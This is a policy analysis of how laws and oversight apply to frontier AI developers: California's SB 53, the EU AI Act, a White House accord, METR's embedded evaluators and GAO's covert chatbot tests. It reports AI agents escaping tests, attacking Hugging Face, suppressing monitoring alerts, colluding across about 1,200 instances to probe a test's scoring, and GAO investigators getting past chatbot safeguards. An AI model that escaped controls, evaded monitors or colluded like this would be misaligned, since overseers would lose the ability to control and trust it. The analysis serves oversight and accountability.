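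A company's warnings can also mislead. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for warning that a privacy failure could happen when it had already discovered one. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic seems to have avoided the most obvious version of this mistake, because it warned that its models might gain access to other people's systems and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. A shareholder might still dispute whether it described those incidents fully, particularly if the FTC's investigation produces new facts.

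Securities law protects people who lose money on shares, so it does nothing directly for a family harmed by a chatbot or an agency whose website an AI agent breaks into. It also tends to give companies more reason to warn of risks than to reduce them. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they weren't warned. An advertiser has the opposite incentive, to mention as few dangers as possible. If OpenAI goes ahead with its own listing, the nine states suing it could compare the risks it describes to investors with what it told parents.

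## California and the European Union: laws that bind developers to published safety plans

Laws against deception can punish a developer for a false promise, but they can't make it promise anything. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the biggest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have promised to. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

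### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most of the duties on "large frontier developers", which are developers of these models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

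The act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The act does not cover ChatGPT's effect on a vulnerable teenager, which is central to the other states' suits against OpenAI.

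A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for handling these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, precautions, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The developer decides what to write about each one. For example, it sets its own thresholds, and it could probably comply while giving outside assessors a modest role.

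The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. If Anthropic published its reasons on time, the act gave California no grounds to object to the new policy itself.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played, which it can do in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it has to keep the full versions for five years, so an investigator could obtain them.

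SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. This makes the ban more lenient than the FTC's test for deception, under which good faith is no defence, but the state doesn't have to show that a statement was likely to influence a customer.

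The act protects employees who report problems, but only those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections don't mention journalists, although a newspaper interview revealed Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

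Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, though employees can bring their own cases over retaliation. Penalties depend on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Developers can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a banned statement or breaking their own framework. The act has no rule for counting violations, so if a company runs a model for 90 days without a safeguard it promised, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or many.

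### Which incidents a developer must report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

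The definition leaves out most of what alarmed people in 2026. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of model weights, only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

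The Medicare breach injured nobody, and nothing suggests it caused close to $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it to California. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face either, unless the agents' escape counts as deceiving OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions an incident that is more likely to qualify. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California would still have to show that the agents had used deception rather than simply switching something off.

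### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first dispute over SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the company's own Preparedness Framework required.

The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with a High cyber rating. OpenAI said this was a misreading but called the wording "ambiguous". It had said in the system card published with GPT-5.3-Codex that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability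 occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think the model had that ability.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This seems right, because a promise doesn't restrain a company much if the company can decide what the promise means in the document that announces the product. If the system card did change the rule, SB 53 would also have required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and justify the change.

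OpenAI would still have to be right about the model's autonomy. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already come top in international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes relying on substitute tests look less cautious, though it doesn't prove the new model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

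A court might excuse a misleading statement about compliance if OpenAI had made it reasonably and in good faith. SB 53 has no such exemption for breaking the framework itself, so an honest misreading would not obviously be a defence. But the state would first have to convince a judge that the Midas Project's reading was correct, and unclear wording would make this harder.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the release is publicly known. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself, because the act lets only the attorney general seek penalties for breaking a framework.

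### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.

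The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53. SB 53 provides for penalties, whereas under the older laws Bonta is also asking for court orders to change OpenAI's conduct and for the company to give up profits. The older laws also do not require him to show that the break-in meets SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape from. OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened. If the state can prove this, it will have shown a fairly direct contradiction between a safety claim and the company's conduct, which the other states' cases about ChatGPT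 mostly lack.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, which cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published since the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations.

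Bonta's office had announced a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served a subpoena about "cybersecurity incidents and risks" involving OpenAI and its models. In November the office complained that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had agreed a year earlier to give the office timely information about its operations. The office evidently did not find regular meetings sufficient. It has also been strengthening its expertise through a new AI oversight programme, and appears to be hiring for it, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which cites a Reuters interview.

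Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business that month, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult for a group whose main concern is public safety. In 2023, though, California's highest court accepted that an organisation's staff time could count as such a loss.

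### What the EU requires

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, inform those companies about a model's abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk.

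The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by having people attack it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. These duties apply regardless of what the developer has promised. They are quite general, and the act itself does not set the level of cyber ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

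The EU added some detail in a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies and others. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it obeys the act.

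Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework, much as in California, and sends the Commission a report on each model. It must also consider four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed mass manipulation from the critical risks in its framework three months before the code came out. By signing the code, OpenAI accepted an outside list that included manipulation, though each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

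The code also sets shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if the breach injured no one, compared with California's usual 15 days.

### The Commission's powers and its first requests

The Commission acts through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) relays a German report that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers say. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins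 enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and the office has set up a channel for whistleblowers.

Within a month of gaining these powers, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably too late, because Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had confirmed the requests to Euractiv by 26 August. In one set of requests, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

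The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". The label may matter because the Commission distinguishes simple requests from requests made by formal decision, which companies have less room to refuse. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that the form of the October letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public.

The October letters concerned the attack on Hugging Face and three break-ins by Anthropic's models. According to Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta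 a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and thought that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. OpenAI had disclosed this about GPT-6 Astra in its system card. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further decline beyond "a limit", and a regulator that can require an answer might find out what OpenAI meant.

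Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, relies on unnamed sources. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

#### Whether the act covers a test that escapes

The Commission may have trouble applying the act to these incidents. The act generally exempts research, development and testing before a product reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think it doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation.

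A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took the opposing view. He agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they start to if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources described a somewhat different theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

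The official's view makes sense as policy, because an intrusion does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. It is harder to defend as law, because a developer would not know which rules governed an experiment until it had gone wrong, and a court might say that the legislators should have written the exemption differently. The Commission could also argue that the research exemption doesn't apply because the model was acting in real-world conditions once it reached Hugging Face's servers, although OpenAI had not intended to test it there.

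### Comparing the two laws

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The developer, on ten subjects listed in the act | Legislators set general duties; independent experts wrote the voluntary code; developers write their own frameworks under it |
| Who may inspect | No inspector under the act; the attorney general can subpoena documents under other powers | The Commission, which can demand documents and evaluate models |
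| Who enforces | The attorney general, by suing for penalties; employees can sue over retaliation | The Commission, whose decisions companies can challenge in the EU's courts |
| Power to remove a model | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum fines differ greatly for a large company. For a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' turnover. The maximum for one violation of SB 53 would be $1 million, or about 13 minutes' turnover. California would have to prove 1,200 violations, each warranting the maximum, to match the EU fine.

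These are upper limits, and the Commission would presumably reserve the full 3% for a serious case. The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company like OpenAI, the lawsuit is probably a bigger risk under SB 53 than the penalty. The attorney general could obtain internal documents and argue publicly that the company broke its own rules, and other plaintiffs could then use those documents and arguments.

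California's Unfair Competition Law has a lower penalty, $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but a court might count each person misled as a separate violation. With a million users misled, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion, although judges have wide discretion over penalties and might well find that excessive. If the court instead counted each of the 80 losses of control once, the total would be $200,000 per defendant.

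The EU's advantage in inspection is still mostly theoretical, since nothing public shows that the Commission has yet used its power to evaluate a model. In November, three AI policy groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament warned in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, such as those about computing power and test results.

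### Other states and federal attempts to override them

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach as SB 53 but is stricter in some respects. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Other states have taken up similar measures, such as Illinois's SB 315.

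The federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating AI, so far without much success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

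The administration has also lobbied legislatures directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican like the president, sponsored Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much like SB 53. In February 2026 the White House sent the leader of the state's Senate a letter calling it "an unfixable bill", and it later died in that chamber (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

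In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department, so a lawsuit can lead a state to change its law without settling whether the state was entitled to pass it.

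Congress could clearly override state laws by statute. A House draft in June would have frozen state AI laws for three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing it. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Much of SB 53 deals with those subjects.

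On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn this into "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The full text was not yet out at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027, which makes a sweeping override of state laws less likely. Any law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to overcome his veto.

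At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states and that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The burden on small businesses is a weak argument against SB 53 in particular, since its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Conflicting deadlines and definitions are a more realistic complaint.

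SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's, if the federal standard is at least as strict. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the Pentagon could to some extent negotiate contracts that exempt developers from it.

### Whether these laws enforce only what companies choose to promise

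Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He was criticising OpenAI for allegedly failing to do even that, but his description is also an objection to the law. A developer with a vague framework can hardly violate it, and probably spends less on safety than a developer that has many ways to violate a cautious, detailed one.

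Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a company can't promise nothing, because it has to address all ten subjects in public, where employees, customers and journalists can compare its answers with its rivals'. If it weakens a commitment, it has to give its reasons. It also can't secretly abandon a commitment while claiming to keep it, which was the main danger when frameworks were voluntary. There is also a case for letting developers write the first version, because nobody yet knows how to set a good threshold for dangerous cyber ability, and a number that legislators fixed in 2025 might have been useless by the time OpenAI tested Astra.

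The reply works better for some promises than for others. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk would be very hard to enforce. Its rule about when to "halt further development" is much clearer, and in principle Bonta could ask a court whether OpenAI broke it by slowing work on Astra instead of stopping it.

The objection is weaker against the EU, where a developer must reduce systemic risks even if its framework doesn't mention them. But what the act requires in practice still depends largely on frameworks that developers write, and the Commission needs its own technical staff to argue that a framework is inadequate. California needs such staff less to enforce a specific promise, since it can compare the text with what the company did. The drawback is that if California won a case over a word like "halt", every developer would learn to leave the word out, and OpenAI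 was already rewriting its framework in August.

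## The White House accord and outside checks on developers

California and the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, but they usually do so after something has gone wrong. An outsider who works inside the company, or who tests its product without warning, might find the problem sooner. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders check their safety controls. By the end of November, the public had seen two examples of outside scrutiny: Anthropic had given six researchers from another organisation desks and laptops, and government auditors had covertly asked four chatbots for help in planning an attack.

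### What the companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed the one-page accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella was among several executives who attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft's absence is notable because it releases OpenAI's models in its own products and may now pursue artificial general intelligence on its own.

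The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls are working and gets any problems fixed.
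- An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

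Under the commitment to outside audits, auditors would assess only whether a company's controls work as the company intends. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI's staff stay within the 30 minutes the company allows them for ruling out a false alarm, without assessing whether 30 minutes is too long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company with a clean report might therefore not have better controls than one with a critical report.

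The accord resembles part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting fraud at Enron. The act put independent directors in charge of hiring a listed company's auditor. It also created a public board that inspects auditors and can bar them from the work. The accord has independent directors but no equivalent of the public board. The auditors report to the company's own directors, and the four commitments do not include publishing the reports or sending them to the government.

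Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) summarised its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg, however, called it significant that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits and reviews. He has a point, since a company that ignored the accord would now be breaking a promise its leader had signed.

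A company that broke its promise to hire an outside auditor could face a deception case from the FTC, because it is easy to check whether the company hired one. But the agency could do little about a company that kept its promise by hiring a weak auditor.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a group to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. All four report to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities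 of AI and recommend what role the government should play. It is also reviewing how federal agencies learn about AI break-ins, jailbreaks and other failures.

The Force seems to have no legal powers of its own. A president can tell his officials to work together, but he can't give them authority over private companies that Congress has not granted. The Force therefore depends on the powers its members have in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can demand documents and testimony, and Michael's department can refuse to buy a product. Clayton's main job is to oversee the intelligence agencies, which don't regulate software companies.

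The legal basis for the Force's October order that companies report incidents is therefore unclear. On 17 October Clayton discussed a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he used the case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. This suggests he did not think the companies already had a firm legal duty to report.

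Clayton also said that officials had "immediately told Anthropic" to help the organisations its agents had affected, patch their systems and prevent a repetition. This is the Force's most specific known demand of a single company. A company that wants the administration's goodwill has good reason to comply with such a demand, and with the October order to report incidents, whatever the law requires. But no public record shows whether Anthropic did everything officials asked, or which developers have reported incidents. The Force may not know whether companies are reporting every incident either, since it would have to learn of the missing ones some other way.

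Clayton thinks developers are responsible for what their agents do. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites. He thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can address much of the harm, and he opposes a pause in development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compared his approach to aviation, where the government had promoted both flying and safety. But after a fatal ValuJet crash in 1996, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties because critics thought it conflicted with the agency's safety work.

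### METR's researchers inside Anthropic

In September Amodei proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had done so. Six employees of METR, the nonprofit research group whose evidence the FTC also wants, now have Anthropic hardware and office space. They can use internal systems about as freely as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

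This kind of access differs from what METR had before. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it saw five passages the company had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026)). That is a lot for an outsider to see, but METR got answers only to questions it thought to ask, while someone who works in the building can come across a document they didn't know existed.

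Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Each exclusion is easy to justify, but each also makes some claims impossible to check. If conversation records count as customer data, METR probably can't repeat the search for intrusions into Australian sites that Anthropic described to the country's parliament. Companies also often have lawyers investigate serious incidents, and the findings may then be privileged. A change to a model's architecture could affect how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

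#### Freedom to publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove information, but only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly disagree with a removal without revealing what was removed. The terms could have been worse for METR. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they worried about exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

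The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, calling for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. It later said that its report on Anthropic would describe "the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Such disclosures give readers at least some protection against a misleadingly favorable report.

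METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can therefore stop SecureBio from publishing findings about one of the gravest risks, though it said it would consider giving the group more freedom after this review.

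#### Who pays, and who can end it

Evaluators have to be independent of the developer, so they can't, for example, hold its shares or take its money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR can afford to refuse developers' money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But Anthropic chose METR, and experts told Reuters that this also threatens independence. A developer can influence an evaluator without paying it if the evaluator's best research depends on being invited back.

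Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement, since it owns the laptops and offices and no known law requires it to let METR in. The published terms don't include a minimum period or a duty to give reasons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which companies approved what non-public information METR disclosed. According to a reader's comment under that report, a footnote acknowledged that companies could leave at any time without anyone being told. Anthropic has announced the current arrangement, so it could not leave quietly, and ending it would do some damage to its reputation. Bovens would count that damage as a sanction, though not a very reliable one.

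Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against the company, because banks get teams with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

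METR also differs legally from bank examiners, who work for the government and can order a bank to change its practices. The bank can't dismiss them. But METR has an advantage because it can publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings are normally confidential.

METR's record suggests that even short visits are worthwhile. In March a member of its staff reported finding several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from another group, Redwood Research, had also found new vulnerabilities. METR later published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, the second on 5 November. Letting outsiders in also creates a security risk, because it gives attackers another way to reach a developer's secrets. METR disclosed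 in August that someone had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and that attackers had later probed its public systems. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

### What METR learned about the attack on Hugging Face

METR had already conducted an outside investigation of a serious incident, the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

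Hugging Face could hardly have established this alone, because it could see the intrusion on its own servers but presumably not the agents' earlier discussions. METR's count also matters because a single agent breaking out of a test might be a freak result, but when hundreds join in, the developer has to explain why its method of keeping them apart failed.

METR was more cautious about the agents' motive. It concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the main reason for the attack. But a conclusion like this depends heavily on what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect what produced its behaviour.

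An investigation of one incident also can't show how many others there were. When METR's review came out, OpenAI had not yet disclosed the Medicare breach or the dozens of other times it had lost control of agents in testing. Even with a perfect investigation of the Hugging Face attack, an outsider could not have known whether it was typical.

The agents' messages also can't settle how OpenAI's staff acted. To test California's allegation that they missed earlier signs of an escape, an investigator would need staff emails, alarm records and interviews, preferably with some penalty for withholding them. The state can seek this evidence through its lawsuit, whereas METR had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation. METR evidently anticipated this problem, as a post it published on 28 July set out the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should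 share their findings.

### The government's covert tests of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools. GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November.

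GAO chose the four chatbots using survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The agency randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with explosives and two to one about economic damage from an attack on the electricity grid. All four at first refused some requests or otherwise resisted, but the investigators got past the safeguards each time and, in less than 12 hours per chatbot, obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack.

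The investigators then checked the plans by consulting experts and visiting the proposed sites. They judged the plans "largely viable", although one chatbot had suggested a date with no scheduled event and others had got maps wrong or overlooked physical barriers (IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026)). GAO did not say which chatbot produced each result, and it withheld its prompts and methods.

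The test also covered how the companies reacted to the suspicious conversations. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors. The late suspension is arguably as worrying as the answers, because a company with a good monitoring system might be expected to notice someone who spends hours planning an attack.

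#### What the companies said in reply

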